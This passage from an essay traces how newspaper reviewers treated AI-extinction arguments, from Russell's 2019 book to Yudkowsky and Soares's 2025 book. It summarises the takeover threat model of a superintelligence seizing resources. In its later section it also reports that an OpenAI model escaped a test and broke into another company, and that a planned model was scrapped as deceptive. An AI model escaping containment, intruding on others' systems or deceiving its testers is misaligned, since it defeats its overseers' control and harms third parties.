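David Shariatmadari, nonfiction books editor of *The Guardian*, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on 22 September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces machines with goals nobody chose, that a superintelligent one would take the resources people need to live, and that governments must therefore stop anyone from developing powerful general AI. Shariatmadari found the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought that anyone who cares about the future should read its arguments. He also thought people could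 still avert disaster.

Sample had been at least as warm about Russell's book in 2019, when he called its argument convincing. But he ended with enfeeblement, which he considered a more immediate danger than extinction, while the headline of the 2025 review was about how AI could kill everyone. The books account for some of that difference, because Russell offers a design that might make superintelligence safe, while Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build it. Two reviews by different critics, six years apart, are also not enough evidence that the newspaper's position changed.

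Other publications remained divided, although six years of progress in AI had made the subject more prominent. Tom Whipple of *The Times* found Yudkowsky and Soares's claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that the two were "just wrong". In *New Scientist*, Jacob Aron called their argument fatally flawed and preferred to spend the effort on "problems of science fact" such as climate change. Dihal had written something similar about Russell in 2020.

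### The assumptions of 2019

Many of the first reviewers assumed that AI was weak and superintelligence distant. Poole thought machines could do little more than win at chess and read some medical scans, and Dihal wanted only a few people to work on superintelligence. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into another company, and by early October OpenAI had scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive. The politics had changed as well. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reported that Russell was lobbying governments at a summit in New Delhi in February, in a year when analysts expected American companies to spend more than $600 billion on AI. These events make Poole's low opinion of the machines, Leslie's appeal to sixty years of failure and most of Hanson's case for waiting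 outdated. They also make Dihal's "a few" harder to defend, though she could still argue that climate change should come first. They do not settle Hutson's question about whose preferences a machine should serve, or show that Russell's design would work. Vernon's doubt about the people who pay for AI now looks stronger, because Russell says that the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but that any who did so alone would lose to competitors and be thrown out by their investors.
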